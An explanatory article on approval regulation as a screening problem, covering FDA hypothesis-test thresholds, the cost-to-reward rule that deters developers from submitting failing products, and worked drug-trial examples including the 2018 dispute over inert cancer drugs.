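# Approval thresholds for risky technologies and developers' incentives to gather evidence

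## Why approval is a screening problem

Under approval regulation, a developer must test a product and may not sell it until a regulator has examined the results and given permission. New medicines are the standard example. In the United States, a company that wants to sell a drug runs and pays for the trials, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then reviews the evidence. The agency does some research of its own, but it does not test the drugs, as its *Development & Approval Process* explains.

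*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) asks whether approval regulation would suit advanced AI systems. It defines this kind of regulation by two linked powers: the regulator can require tests, and it can veto the product based on the data. Developers follow the regulator's testing instructions because they need the results to get past the veto. They also test more than they otherwise would, because the regulator usually sets a higher bar for release than they would set for themselves.

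Other regimes lack at least one of these powers. Under notification, the developer informs the government and may sell unless the government objects in time. US drug law worked this way from 1938 to 1962, giving officials 60 days to reject an application. Under voluntary testing, the developer decides what to test and whom to tell, and may sell without waiting for the results. Under liability, the developer sells first and pays compensation if a court later holds it responsible for harm. Governments often use several of these regimes alongside approval.

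The approval threshold is the strength of evidence at which the regulator approves a product. It affects which products developers submit as well as which ones pass, because developers know the threshold when they decide whether to submit.

### Hidden information and the order of moves

A developer has usually seen years of laboratory work and early failures before the regulator sees anything. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) attributes drug companies' information advantage to their internal research divisions. In some models the developer knows exactly how good its product is, and in others it only has a better guess than the regulator.

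Economists call this asymmetric information, and they first worked out its consequences in other markets. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Press release* (2001) on that year's economics prize credits George Akerlof with showing how a market can fill up with low-quality goods when sellers know more than buyers, and Joseph Stiglitz with showing what the less informed side can do about it. Stiglitz's best-known case, which he worked out with Michael Rothschild in 1976, is insurance. An insurer cannot see who is healthy, but it can offer a policy with a low premium and a high deductible (the part of each bill that customers pay themselves). Econlib's *Joseph E. Stiglitz* explains that healthy customers find this policy attractive and unhealthy ones do not, so they sort themselves by what they choose. This is called screening, and it lets the insurer learn something about its customers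 without relying on answers that might be false.

A regulator can do the same with a test. In approval, screening means setting a rule under which developers of failing products, those that do not meet the regulator's requirement, stay away by their own choice. Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, sets out the moves in this order:

1. The regulator commits to a public rule that states which test results will lead to approval.
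2. The developer, knowing the rule and knowing something about its product, decides whether to pay for a test. In richer models it also decides how large a test to run.
3. The test produces a result, which depends partly on the product and partly on luck.
4. The regulator applies the rule. If it approves, the developer collects the value of the market; if it refuses, the developer has lost the cost of the test.

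The later literature keeps this structure and calls the regulator the "principal" and the developer the "agent". Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, let the developer choose the size of the trial, with a fixed cost for running it and a further cost for each participant. They show that a developer whose product falls short of the standard, if it applies at all, runs the smallest trial the rules allow, because more data would make a lucky result less likely. Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus (2026), in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, use the same sequence and state an assumption that many of these models need: the developer announces its experiment in advance and does not pick among the results afterwards. They defend this assumption for drugs because the FDA requires companies to register trials before running them.

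The commitment in the first step matters because the regulator will later have a reason to break it. Suppose the rule works perfectly, so that only developers of sound products (those that meet the requirement) apply. Some of those products will have an unlucky trial. The regulator, knowing that nobody else would have applied, would then do best to approve them anyway. But if it did this regularly, developers of failing products would notice that a bad result no longer led to refusal, and they would apply too. A regulator that wants to screen therefore has to refuse some products that it has good reason to believe are sound.

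Carpenter and Ting (2007), in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, model a regulator without this commitment, which judges each application on what it believes when the application comes in. This regulator can deter the worst products but cannot screen out those just below its standard, and the products it approves are often only barely good enough. Actual agencies fall between the two models. Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, announced that the FDA would normally ask for one main trial plus confirmatory evidence, instead of the two trials it had historically relied on. This is the kind of public rule that commitment requires, but the agency kept the right to demand a second trial when a drug's mechanism is unclear or the first trial has a weakness.

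### What the test does

In most of this work, the regulator decides by a hypothesis test. It starts by assuming that the product is failing, meaning that it is no better than the existing standard. It then calculates the p-value, which is the probability that such a product would produce trial results at least as good as the ones observed. A small p-value is evidence against the assumption, so the regulator approves the product when the p-value is at or below the approval threshold, which is very often 5%.

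Suppose the existing treatment for a disease cures half of all patients, and a developer tests a new drug on 160 people. To pass at a 5% threshold, the drug must cure at least 91 of them. A drag that also cures exactly half of patients will reach 91 by luck slightly less than 5% of the time. This is the false-pass rate, the probability that a failing product passes the test by chance. The borderline case matters most because a drug that is clearly worse than the existing treatment will almost never pass. If the new drug's true cure rate is 60%, it will reach 91 about 81% of the time. This probability that a sound product passes is called the test's power.

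The regulator fixes the false-pass rate when it sets the threshold. Power depends on the drug and on the developer's spending as well. A drug that cures 55% is still an improvement, but it would pass this trial only about one time in three. And if the developer of the 60% drug had enrolled 40 people instead of 160, its chance of passing would drop to roughly three in ten. In round figures, a conventional well-sized trial looks like this:

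| | Passes the test | Does not pass |
|---|---|---|
| Failing product | 5% (false-pass rate) | 95% |
| Sound product | 80% (power) | 20% |

The quality of what reaches the market depends heavily on how many sound and failing products developers submit, which the table does not specify. If they submit 100 of each, the regulator can expect to approve 80 sound products and 5 failing ones, so about one approval in seventeen is a mistake. If they submit another 1,000 failing products, the regulator can expect the same test to pass 55 failing products alongside the 80 sound ones, so about four approvals in ten are mistakes.

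Tetenov thinks a regulator has reason to fear such large numbers of failing products, because sound innovations are scarce, but anyone can produce almost any number of ideas without merit, and each has some chance of passing. Bates and colleagues (2022) warn in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* that a lower standard of evidence encourages developers to run more trials of products that are less likely to work.

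An ordinary hypothesis test does not by itself deter a developer from submitting a product it knows to be failing. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) gives the example of a company that knows its product is a placebo. A 5% threshold caps the company's chance of success at 5%, but a 5% chance at a very large market may still be worth the cost of the test. Whether the company stays away depends on how that cost compares with the value of approval, and *An economic theory of statistical testing* (Tetenov, 2016) derives the right threshold from that ratio. A rule is incentive-aligned if no developer can expect to profit from submitting a product it knows to be failing. Bates and colleagues call this property "incentive-compatible", and *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) calls it "null-deterring".

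Screening also helps explain why regulators should use thresholds as strict as 5%. If a regulator only had to choose between a new product and the old one on existing evidence, the obvious choice would be whichever did better, even slightly, which amounts to a threshold of 50%. Treating wrongful approvals as worse than wrongful refusals can justify a stricter threshold, but the weights have to be enormous. In Tetenov's earlier calculations, which count each mistake by the size of the loss it causes, a regulator must weigh wrongful approvals 102 times as heavily as wrongful refusals to justify 5%, and 970 times as heavily to justify 1%. Few people would defend such numbers. A strict threshold is easier to defend if it is also meant to discourage applications that the regulator never wants to receive.

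The FDA's change of default illustrates the two ways of thinking. Prasad and Makary calculate that an inert substance would pass a single trial 250 times in 10,000 and two trials in a row only 6 times in 10,000. (The conventional 5% threshold covers surprising results in both directions, and only half of those favour the drug.) They argue that the second trial guarded against companies testing inert substances, and that modern biology gives companies and the agency other ways to recognise a drug that works. They may be right, but their comparison holds the substance fixed and changes only the rule. It does not count how many more weak candidates companies would bring forward under the easier rule, which saves them between $30 million and $150 million for each trial they no longer have to run, by estimates that Prasad and Makary cite. They expect "a surge in drug development". How much of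 that surge will consist of sound drugs depends on who applies, which the two pass rates do not measure.

### False approvals and missed approvals

A regulator can make two kinds of error. In a false approval, or Type I error, it approves a failing product, and in a missed approval, or Type II error, a sound product does not reach the market.

Carpenter and Ting illustrate each error with a well-known example. Merck withdrew the arthritis drug Vioxx in 2004, after a trial found that it doubled the rate of heart attacks and strokes. They cite an FDA epidemiologist's estimate that it caused 27,000 to 55,000 deaths over about four years. For the opposite error, critics of the agency point to beta-blockers, a class of heart drugs that reached American patients late. One critic estimated that the delay of a single such drug caused more than 10,000 deaths a year, but Carpenter and Ting warn that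 this figure rests on no rigorous method and that they know of no study that has confirmed it. The evidence on delay is weaker because a drug that is not on sale has no users for epidemiologists to study, as they could with Vioxx.

Missed approvals are harder still to see when the product never reaches the regulator, and a sound product can go missing in three ways.

The regulator may refuse it after an unlucky or undersized trial. In the table above this happens to one sound product in five.

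A developer may never submit a drug it believes in, because the trial costs too much given the chance of approval and the size of the market. Hossain and colleagues count these unsubmitted drugs as errors by the regulator, just as they count refusals, and single out cheap drugs and drugs for rare diseases, where revenue is low relative to the cost of testing.

A product may also never be developed, because a company that expects a costly trial and an uncertain decision can drop a line of research years before it has anything to submit. Carpenter and Ting note that the regulator's expected behaviour can affect research and development in this way, shaping which products exist as well as which ones come up for review.

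Of these, only refusals appear in the regulator's records as decisions, and the file won't show that the product was sound. The rest leave almost no trace. Successful screening leaves no trace either. When applications fall after a regulator tightens its rule, the missing ones might be failing products that the rule was meant to deter, sound products that could no longer cover their costs, or both. Tetenov remarks that the distribution of deterred applicants is "completely hidden from the regulator". An agency that judges itself by its own files will therefore tend to notice false approvals and some refusals, but miss the threshold's other effects.

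### Effectiveness and safety

Nearly all of these models are about whether a product works. The unknown is something like a cure rate, which every trial participant provides information about, and a failing product does nothing useful. Screening can also apply to safety, since a developer can know privately that its product is dangerous. But safety differs from effectiveness in two ways that affect how well a test can screen products.

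A dangerous product can pass a trial if the harm it causes is rare. A side effect that strikes one user in 10,000 will not occur at all in about three out of four trials with 3,000 participants. Carpenter and Ezell observe that drug regulation has been fortunate because reviewers mostly know which harms to look for, such as liver damage, and those harms tend to be common enough to detect with ordinary statistics.

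The other is that the harm may fall on people who are not customers. Someone who buys a useless drug may eventually stop buying it, which gives the developer some reason of its own to care whether the drug works. But a pollutant injures the neighbours of the factory that uses it, and Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility that risks from AI could spread from one party to another as an infection does. The buyers may still be satisfied, and approval is then worth as much to the developer of a harmful product as to the developer of a safe one.

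## Calculating who will apply for approval

A developer that knows its product is failing can still work out whether an application is worth the money. It pays the cost of the test, C, whatever the result. It collects the reward, R, only if the product passes, and for a failing product the chance of passing is the false-pass rate. R is the profit that approval would bring over the product's life, after the costs of making and selling it but before the cost of the test. The expected profit from applying is therefore:

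false-pass rate × R − C

A developer that cares only about expected profit will apply when this is positive. Dividing by R gives the condition under which it stays away:

false-pass rate ≤ C/R

Suppose a test costs a twentieth of what approval is worth. Bluffing, which means applying with a product the developer knows to be failing, is then not profitable if failing products pass at most one time in twenty. (At exactly one in twenty the developer breaks even, and in the models it then does not apply.) A developer with a sound product makes the same calculation using the test's power, the probability that a sound product passes, instead of the false-pass rate. It applies if the power is greater than C/R, the test's cost divided by the value of approval. The test therefore separates the two kinds of developer when C/R is at least the false-pass rate but less than the power.

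### A $10 million trial

Bates and colleagues open *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* with a trial that costs $10 million and passes 5% of failing drugs and 80% of sound ones. They then change only the size of the market. The average result for a company that runs the trial is:

| | Approval worth $100 million (C/R = 10%) | Approval worth $1 billion (C/R = 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Failing drug | loses $5 million | gains $40 million |
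| Sound drug | gains $70 million | gains $790 million |

The regulator uses the same test in both markets. In the smaller market, only companies with sound drugs run trials, so every approved drug works. In the larger market, companies with failing drugs run trials too. If there are 20 failing drugs for each sound one, the regulator can expect to approve five failing drugs for every four sound ones, so about 56% of the drugs it approves don't work.

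Bates and colleagues restore deterrence in the larger market by cutting the false-pass rate to 0.5%, at which a failing drug loses $5 million on average, though any rate up to 1% would have been enough. In the smaller market, the 5% test is stricter than deterrence requires. A 10% rate would also have kept the failing drugs away, so the regulator refuses some sound drugs for no gain. The rule requires stronger evidence when more money is at stake, even if the drug and the disease are the same. Risk-averse companies are easier to deter than this arithmetic implies, but some with sound drugs may also stay away.

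The calculation doesn't depend on what is wrong with the product, so it applies to dangerous products as well as useless ones. But the false-pass rate can be very high when the harm is rare. If the regulator approved a product whenever no one in a 3,000-person trial had the one-in-10,000 side effect described earlier, the false-pass rate would be about 74%. A $50 million trial would then deter the developer only if approval were worth less than about $67 million.

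### Why a cautious regulator would choose C/R

Keeping out every failing product is a demanding aim, but Tetenov defends it as the cautious choice for a regulator that does not know what mix of products developers have. Such a regulator can pick the rule whose worst case is least bad, an approach decision theorists call the minimax criterion.

The criterion gives a useless answer if developers submit products regardless of the approval rule. In the worst case every product is failing, and since any test sometimes passes a failing product, the regulator can avoid harm only by approving nothing. The economist Charles Manski reached this result in 2004, and it led him to question whether the criterion was useful. Tetenov's model avoids this result because developers can choose not to apply. If the false-pass rate is below C/R, nobody submits a failing product, so the regulator does no harm even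 when every product is failing. No rule could do better in that case, and when some products are sound, this rule also approves some of them.

Many thresholds are strict enough to achieve this. To choose among them, Tetenov ranks products by quality, with zero as the point at which approval does neither good nor harm, and assumes that better products are more likely to pass. He sets the threshold so that a product of zero quality passes with probability C/R, which means that its developer breaks even. Developers of better products can then expect a profit and apply, while developers of worse ones would expect a loss and do not. A stricter threshold would reject more of the beneficial products and deter developers whose products are only slightly better than zero. It would not keep out any additional harmful products, because their developers already stay out. A looser threshold would lead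 developers of slightly harmful products to apply.

Tetenov proves that a regulator with some idea of the mix of sound and failing products always does best with a threshold looser than C/R, and that its best threshold moves back towards C/R as the share of failing products it expects approaches 100%. If the regulator relaxes the threshold slightly from C/R, the failing products that start to apply are barely below the standard, so approving them does almost no harm, while every sound product has a better chance of passing. The regulator can learn little from experience about what share of failing products to expect, because it never sees the developers it deters.

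The argument so far assumes that developers know exactly how good their products are. Tetenov extends it to developers that have only a rough idea by adding the condition that the reward must not grow faster and faster with quality. In his example of a reward that does, approval is worth nothing to the developer if the product turns out to be harmful, 1 unit if it makes no difference, and 10 units if it is good. The trial costs half a unit, so the rule sets the threshold at 50%. A developer that thinks its product is 90% likely to be harmful and 10% likely to be good still expects to gain about a third of a unit by testing it, while the regulator should expect more harm than benefit from the same trial. The developer honestly hopes for a success, and the large reward for a good product makes the trial worthwhile to it despite the poor odds. Viviano and colleagues prove that if the reward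 is the same whatever the product's quality, the rule is safe regardless of what the developer believes.

To use the rule, a regulator must estimate C and R, both of which the developer knows better. Viviano and colleagues show that if the regulator uses the lowest plausible cost and the highest plausible reward, its threshold will be stricter than necessary but will still deter developers from seeking approval for failing products. They also raise the possibility of requiring companies to declare their fixed and variable costs when they register a trial.

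Viviano and colleagues mainly study trials that support several claims at once, for example that a drug works in each of three groups of patients. Each successful claim opens another part of the market, while much of the trial's cost stays the same, so C/R falls. They use an estimate that 46% of the roughly $20 million cost of an average late-stage trial is fixed. If 2.5% is the right threshold for a single claim, they calculate that it should fall to 1.6% for each of two claims and 1.3% for each of three. If costs rose in proportion to the number of claims, the threshold could stay at 2.5%. By the same logic, a single-claim trial of twice the usual size could have a threshold of 3.2%, because the developer spends more on it.

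### The average drug and the best-selling drug

Tetenov's 2016 paper puts the threshold for an average Phase III trial, the last and largest stage of human trials before approval, at around 15%. *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives* (Tetenov, 2017) explains the calculation. Tetenov had no figures for individual drugs, so he built a representative drug from a confidential survey of drug companies, in which Phase III trials cost $119.2 million on average. For the reward, the average profit on an approved drug, he used $802 million. This was the amount companies spent on research and development for each drug that won approval, and a separate analysis of sales had found that average profits were about as large. Dividing the trial cost by the reward gives 14.9%.

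By this estimate, the FDA's conventional test, which a useless drug passes 2.5% of the time, is six times as strict as it needs to be for the average drug. But a company that meant to bluff would choose a more lucrative market. Drugs in the top tenth by sales earn 5.5 times the average, and with the same trial cost their threshold is 2.7%, close to the conventional 2.5%.

Both of Tetenov's inputs are averages over drugs that companies mostly believed in, and a bluffer's figures would differ. A useless drug would probably earn less than the average approved one because some doctors would notice that it did nothing, which makes bluffing less attractive than Tetenov estimates. But a bluffer would also look for a cheaper trial than the average, which makes bluffing more attractive. Tetenov notes that a regulator committed to a conventional threshold could instead change the costs and rewards,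 and cites the US Orphan Drug Act, which tried to lower the cost of trials and raise the reward for drugs that treat rare conditions.

### Three versions of FDA practice

Bates and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to three simplified versions of the FDA's procedures. Their "standard" protocol requires success in two separate trials. Their "modernized" protocol, which they name after a 1997 law, requires one trial with a stricter threshold. Their "accelerated" protocol has two trials and needs only one of them to succeed. They assume that the trials cost $50 million in total and calculate what a company could expect to gain or lose by testing a placebo:

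| Protocol | False-pass rate | Approval worth $1 billion | Approval worth $10 billion | Approval worth $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.000625 | −$49 million | −$44 million | +$13 million |
| Modernized | 0.005 | −$45 million | $0 | +$450 million |
| Accelerated | 0.0494 | −$1 million | +$444 million | +$4.9 billion |

Bluffing pays when the reward for approval exceeds the trial cost divided by the false-pass rate. That threshold is $80 billion under the standard protocol, $10 billion under the modernized one and about $1 billion under the accelerated one. Bluffing therefore pays under all three protocols when approval is worth $100 billion, and under the accelerated protocol it also pays at $10 billion. It roughly breaks even under the modernized protocol at $10 billion and under the accelerated one at $1 billion.

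The extreme cells warrant some caution. Bates and colleagues acknowledge that the accelerated protocol is looser than the FDA's typical behaviour, but note that the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one trial succeeded and another failed. They justify the $100 billion column by citing drugs with sales above that figure. Profits are lower than sales, so very few drugs, if any, would earn the $80 billion in profit at which the two-trial standard stops deterring developers from seeking approval for placebos.

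However, the FDA no longer requires two trials by default. Even in 2020, more than half of the 49 new medicines that reached the market had only a single pivotal trial behind them, according to BioPharma Dive. The agency revised its draft guidance in 2026 to match the new default. The law firm Arnold & Porter interprets the revision as widening the circumstances in which one trial with confirmatory evidence will be enough (*FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness*, 2026).

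A single trial at the conventional threshold has a false-pass rate of 2.5%, which is between those of the modernized and accelerated protocols. Bluffing becomes profitable once approval is worth $2 billion if the trial costs $50 million, or $1 billion if it costs $25 million. These figures ignore the confirmatory evidence, which should stop some useless drugs that passed the trial by luck. The FDA may also require a more convincing result when there is only one trial. Bates and colleagues cite a count of drugs it approved on a single pivotal trial between 2012 and 2016, excluding drugs for cancer and rare diseases. All of them had p-values below 0.005. If the agency always required that level, a useless drug would pass at most 0.25% of the time, and a $50 million trial would deter bluffing for any reward up to $20 billion.

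### Which costs and which profits to count

The $50 million trial cost matters a great deal to these results, and published estimates differ by more than a factor of ten. Among those that Bates and colleagues collect are a median of $20 million in direct costs for one Phase III trial, a median of $50 million for the pivotal trials behind a drug, and an average of $314 million for all of a drug's Phase III work, including the return that the company could have earned by investing the money elsewhere. They settle on $50 million because a company with a placebo would choose small, cheap trials. The highest false-pass rate that still deters bluffing under each estimate is:

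| Cost of testing | Approval worth $1 billion | Approval worth $10 billion | Approval worth $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| $50 million | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| $314 million | 31% | 3.1% | 0.31% |

A test with a 2.5% false-pass rate deters bluffing for a $1 billion market if the trial costs $50 million, but not if it costs $20 million. For a $10 billion market, it deters bluffing only at the highest of the three trial costs. Tetenov's 15% and the warnings from Bates and colleagues come from the same formula. They differ because Tetenov uses an average trial cost and an average profit, while Bates and colleagues use a low trial cost and also consider unusually profitable drugs.

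Counting the whole cost of developing a drug would make deterrence look much stronger. Whether that cost belongs in C depends on when the developer finds out its product is failing. Suppose a company has spent $300 million on a drug when early trials show it does not work. A final trial would cost $50 million, a useless drug would pass it 5% of the time, and approval is worth $2 billion. If the company stops, it has lost $300 million. If it carries on, it spends another $50 million for an expected return of $100 million, which reduces its expected loss to $250 million. The $300 million is gone either way, so it cannot deter the company from running the trial.

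The same company would never have set out to develop a drug it knew was useless, because it would have spent $350 million for an expected return of $100 million. The total cost of development therefore discourages companies from starting work on a drug they expect to fail, but only the remaining cost discourages them from continuing with one that has disappointed them. Companies are probably tempted more often to continue with a disappointing drug than to start a useless one. Bates and colleagues remark that the supply of abandoned drug candidates seems almost infinite, and they worry that a loose standard would bring many of them back into trials.

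The reward for approval may also be worth less than the full market. Insurers may refuse to pay much for a drug with little evidence that it works, patients may sue, and a company that sells useless drugs may find it harder to convince regulators and buyers next time. Bates and colleagues list all of these as limitations of their calculation, along with the possibility that the FDA may demand further evidence.

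### The dispute over inert cancer drugs

Most of these questions came up in a public argument about cancer drugs in 2018. In *Low-value approvals and high prices might incentivize ineffective drug development*, Prasad, McCabe and Mailankody (2018) argued that a company could now hypothetically profit from running trials of chemically inert compounds. They blamed high prices and regulators' willingness to accept any statistically significant improvement in a single trial. They did not accuse companies of doing this, and said that the drugs then in development were certainly better than inert ones.

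A *New York Times* editorial cited the piece as a "study", although it was a short comment that outside experts had not reviewed. The Cancer Letter, an oncology newsletter, then sent it to three anonymous reviewers and printed their reports, with replies from Prasad and McCabe, in *Reviews of Prasad's "thought experiment"*.

The original calculation put the cost of a Phase III cancer trial at $22 million. If one inert compound in 20 passes, a company needs 20 trials on average for each success, costing about $440 million in total. Prasad and his co-authors compared this with $1.67 billion, the median revenue of ten cancer drugs at a median of four years after approval. The condition for making a profit is the same for 20 trials as for one, because 20 trials cost less than the reward exactly when C/R, the cost of one trial divided by the reward, is below one in 20, or 5%. Here C/R is about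 1.3%.

Two reviewers objected that only half of the surprising results at a conventional 5% threshold favour the drug, so the company would need 40 trials, not 20. Prasad and McCabe replied that they had meant a 5% threshold that counts only results in the drug's favour, and that 40 trials would cost $880 million, still well below $1.67 billion. In Goldberg's *Prasad* (2018), an interview with the newsletter's editor, Prasad added that the FDA had sometimes been more lenient than his calculation assumed. For example, he said the agency had approved olaratumab, a sarcoma drug, based on a trial with a threshold that an inert compound would meet one time in ten. An editor's note pointed out that this was a smaller Phase II trial and that the drug had received accelerated approval, with a confirmatory trial still under way.

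The reviewers' stronger objection was that revenue is not profit. One of them applied a profit margin of 30%, which cut the reward to $500 million, and added the cost of Phase I and Phase II trials, which raised the cost of each attempt to $39 million and of 40 attempts to $1.56 billion. On those numbers C/R is 7.8%, about three times the false-pass rate, and the scheme loses a lot of money. Prasad and McCabe answered that the $1.67 billion covered only the first four years of sales, and that a typical drug has about 14 years without competition, in which it would bring in $5.4 billion. They also rejected the profit margin, but the reviewer was right to insist on it, since a company has to make and sell its drug whether or not the drug works. Applying the 30% margin to the longer period gives a reward of about $1.6 billion, almost the same as the reviewer's estimate of the cost of 40 attempts.

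Another reviewer pointed out that the earlier trials are a filter as well as an expense. If an inert compound has a 10% chance of getting through Phase II and then a 2.5% chance of getting through Phase III, only one in 400 will reach the market. Even if early testing costs only $5 million per compound, the company would need a profit of more than $2.5 billion from its one success.

Prasad and McCabe replied that these costs were already sunk, because companies own many compounds that have been through early testing for one cancer and are deciding which to try in another. They cited a study of failed Phase III trials, in which 6% had followed no Phase II trial, 31% an inconclusive one and 18% a negative one. The reviewer who had added up the early costs was not persuaded, and wrote that portfolios of tested compounds "do not just fall out of the sky".

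The two sides were answering different questions. Testing inert compounds looks unattractive as a plan for starting a business once the early costs are included. For a company that already has a disappointing compound, those costs are irrelevant, and 40 further trials at $22 million each would cost $880 million against a reward of about $1.6 billion. The study of failed trials shows that companies do go ahead after weak or missing early results, though it cannot show that they expected to fail.

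Even this version assumes that a lucky p-value is enough for approval. One reviewer objected that applications to the FDA are "fat documents" containing laboratory work, early human trials and exhaustive detail about the main trial, which give the agency other chances to notice that a drug does nothing. Prasad and McCabe conceded that the real system was not as bad as their thought experiment, but maintained that it was probably not much better. Nobody in the exchange estimated how many ineffective drugs with lucky results a careful reading would catch. If the FDA turned away half of them, a company would need 80 trials for each approval, at a cost of $1.76 billion, and the expected profit would disappear.

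## Setting the threshold without driving sound products away

A false-pass rate at or below C/R keeps out failing products, but tightening the rule further also loses sound ones, because the regulator refuses some and the developers of others decide not to apply. Hossain and colleagues calculate how these missed approvals change with the threshold. In their model, the developer also chooses how many people to test, a number held fixed in the calculations so far.

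### How large a trial to run

In their model, a drug cures each patient with a certain probability, which the developer knows and the regulator does not. The regulator wants to approve drugs that cure at least as large a share of patients as the existing treatment does. This share is the baseline. If the drug cures a share q of patients, the baseline is b and the trial has n participants, the drug's chance of passing is approximately:

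Φ( [ (q − b)√n − z√(b(1 − b)) ] / √(q(1 − q)) )

The number z depends only on the threshold (it is 1.645 at 5% and 2.326 at 1%), and Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal curve. The developer multiplies this probability by R, subtracts the cost of the trial, and finds the n with the largest profit. If even that n gives a loss, the developer does not apply.

If a drug is worse than the baseline, q − b is negative, so its developer runs the smallest trial allowed. If the drug is better, extra participants raise the chance of passing, but eventually by less and less. The developer stops adding participants when one more would cost more than it adds to expected revenue.

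Hossain and colleagues prove that if a drug is worth testing, every better drug is too. Under any given threshold, developers therefore apply only with drugs above a certain quality, and loosening the threshold lowers that cut-off.

Suppose the existing treatment cures 50% of patients, approval is worth $600 million, and a trial costs $20 million plus $100,000 for each participant, with a minimum of 100 participants. The formula then gives these results:

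| Approval threshold | Lowest cure rate at which developers apply | Failing drugs that apply | Sound drugs that stay away | Best trial for a drug that cures 53% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 52.2% | none | those that cure 50% to 52.2% | 2,700 people, 79% chance of passing |
| 5% | 50% | none | none | 1,950 people, 84% chance of passing |
| 10% | about 48.2% | those that cure 48.2% to 50% | none | 1,550 people, 86% chance of passing |

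The last column shows that when the regulator loosens the threshold, the developer runs a smaller trial to save money. A smaller trial is less likely to succeed, but Hossain and colleagues prove that this never outweighs the benefit of the easier test. If the developer of a sound drug applies, the drug is at least as likely to pass under a looser threshold as under a stricter one.

### The critical threshold

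In this example, 5% is what Hossain and colleagues call the critical threshold, at which the developer of a drug exactly at the baseline breaks even. It is easy to calculate. When q equals b, the term containing n disappears from the formula, and the chance of passing equals the threshold whatever the size of the trial. The developer gains nothing from extra participants, so it runs the smallest trial, and it breaks even at:

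critical threshold = cost of the smallest trial / R

The C/R rule applies again, but C is now the cost of the cheapest trial the regulator will accept. Here C/R is $30 million divided by $600 million, or 5%.

Below the critical threshold, nobody submits a failing drug, so tightening the rule cannot prevent any false approvals. It can only add missed approvals, by discouraging developers whose drugs are slightly better than the baseline and by rejecting more of the drugs they submit. Above the critical threshold, developers submit every sound drug but also some failing ones, and both pass more often as the rule loosens. A regulator that cares about both errors should therefore never go below the critical threshold, whatever mix of drugs it expects and however heavily it weighs false approvals. How far above it to go depends on the mix and the weights. Hossain and colleagues suggest staying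 close to it where false approvals are very harmful.

In the formula, the critical threshold also depends on the minimum size of a trial, which the regulator sets. If the regulator raised the minimum in the example from 100 participants to 400, the cheapest trial would cost $60 million and the critical threshold would rise to 10%. Developers of failing drugs would still stay out, and every sound drug would have a better chance of passing than under the old rule. The developer of the 53% drug would have tested far more than 400 people anyway. The approach works less well for rare diseases, where 400 patients may be hard to find.

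A minimum trial size matters even more for safety. A developer that suspects its product causes a rare injury also has reason to run the smallest trial it can, because a small trial will probably miss the injury. The one-in-10,000 side effect described earlier has about a 74% chance of not appearing in a 3,000-person trial, and reducing that chance to 5% would take about 30,000 people.

### Refusals can rise under an easier rule

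A regulator that looks only at the drugs it receives can draw the wrong conclusion from loosening its threshold. Suppose that developers have 100 sound drugs, of which 50 cure 60% of patients and 50 cure 52%, and that costs are the same as in the first example:

| Approval threshold | Sound drugs submitted | Approved | Refused | Never submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 49 | 1 | 50 |
| 5% | 100 | 79 | 21 | 0 |

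At 1%, only the developers of the better drugs apply, and nearly all of them succeed. At 5%, the developers of the 52% drugs apply too, but these drugs are so slightly better than the existing treatment that even a trial of 2,200 people fails about four times in ten. Refusals of sound drugs rise from one to 21, although patients gain 30 more drugs that work. Even if the regulator could later discover which refused drugs were sound, its records would make the easier rule look worse than the stricter one. If it then tightened the rule again, nearly all of those refusals would disappear, but patients would lose the 30 additional drugs.

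Hossain and colleagues find that the pattern depends on how good the available drugs are. In their simulations the baseline is again 50%, and the drugs' cure rates follow a bell curve. When the average drug cures 53%, many are only slightly better than the baseline, and loosening the threshold leads developers to submit enough of these that refusals rise. With an average of 62%, refusals rise at first and then fall, because once developers are submitting most of the weaker sound drugs, further loosening mainly helps drugs they were already submitting. With an average of 67%, refusals fall throughout. In all three cases the total number of missed approvals, including drugs that nobody submits, never rises as the threshold loosens towards its critical level.

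To see the total, a regulator would need information beyond its own files, such as a count of compounds that companies dropped after promising early trials. Even that count would be hard to interpret, since companies drop compounds for many reasons.

### The critical threshold for cancer drugs

Hossain and colleagues use public figures to estimate critical thresholds for three kinds of product. They put the median fixed cost at $648 million for cancer drugs, $141 million for heart drugs and $886 million for vaccines, and conclude that a 5% threshold is about right for a product with typical revenue in each group. For a cancer drug that would earn $5 billion over its lifetime, they calculate a critical threshold of between 10% and 20%. If so, a 5% threshold drives away some sound cancer drugs with modest sales without stopping any additional failing ones. They add that a government seeking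 lower drug prices should also consider a looser threshold, because lower prices reduce the reward for approval but not the cost of testing.

The cancer estimate counts research and development as part of the cost of applying, although a company deciding whether to test a disappointing compound has already spent that money. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* cites a median of $48 million for a pivotal trial, with the middle half of trials costing between $20 million and $102 million. Hossain and colleagues also use revenue where the developer would use profit, which pushes the estimate the other way. The critical threshold for the $5 billion drug varies widely with these two choices. (The second column applies the 30% profit margin from the dispute over inert cancer drugs.)

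| Cost counted | Reward is all revenue ($5 billion) | Reward is 30% of revenue ($1.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| All development ($648 million) | 13% | 43% |
| Pivotal trial only ($48 million) | 1% | 3.2% |

The bottom right figure is the best guide to whether a company would bluff with a compound it already has. If the regulator set the threshold at 13% instead, such a company would spend $48 million for an expected return of $195 million. The $648 million figure matters for the earlier decision to start developing a drug.

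The model also matches FDA practice less closely than it seems to. In the model, a drug exactly at the baseline passes 5% of the time, whereas a useless drug passes the FDA's conventional test only 2.5% of the time.

Hossain and colleagues consider the objection that a threshold loose enough for a $5 billion drug would encourage companies hoping for $25 billion to bluff. They answer that an ineffective drug would rarely earn that much, because doctors and later studies would generally discover that it doesn't work. This answer is plausible for drugs that do nothing, but much less plausible for a product that works well for its buyers and harms other people.

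### Developers that are unsure of their product

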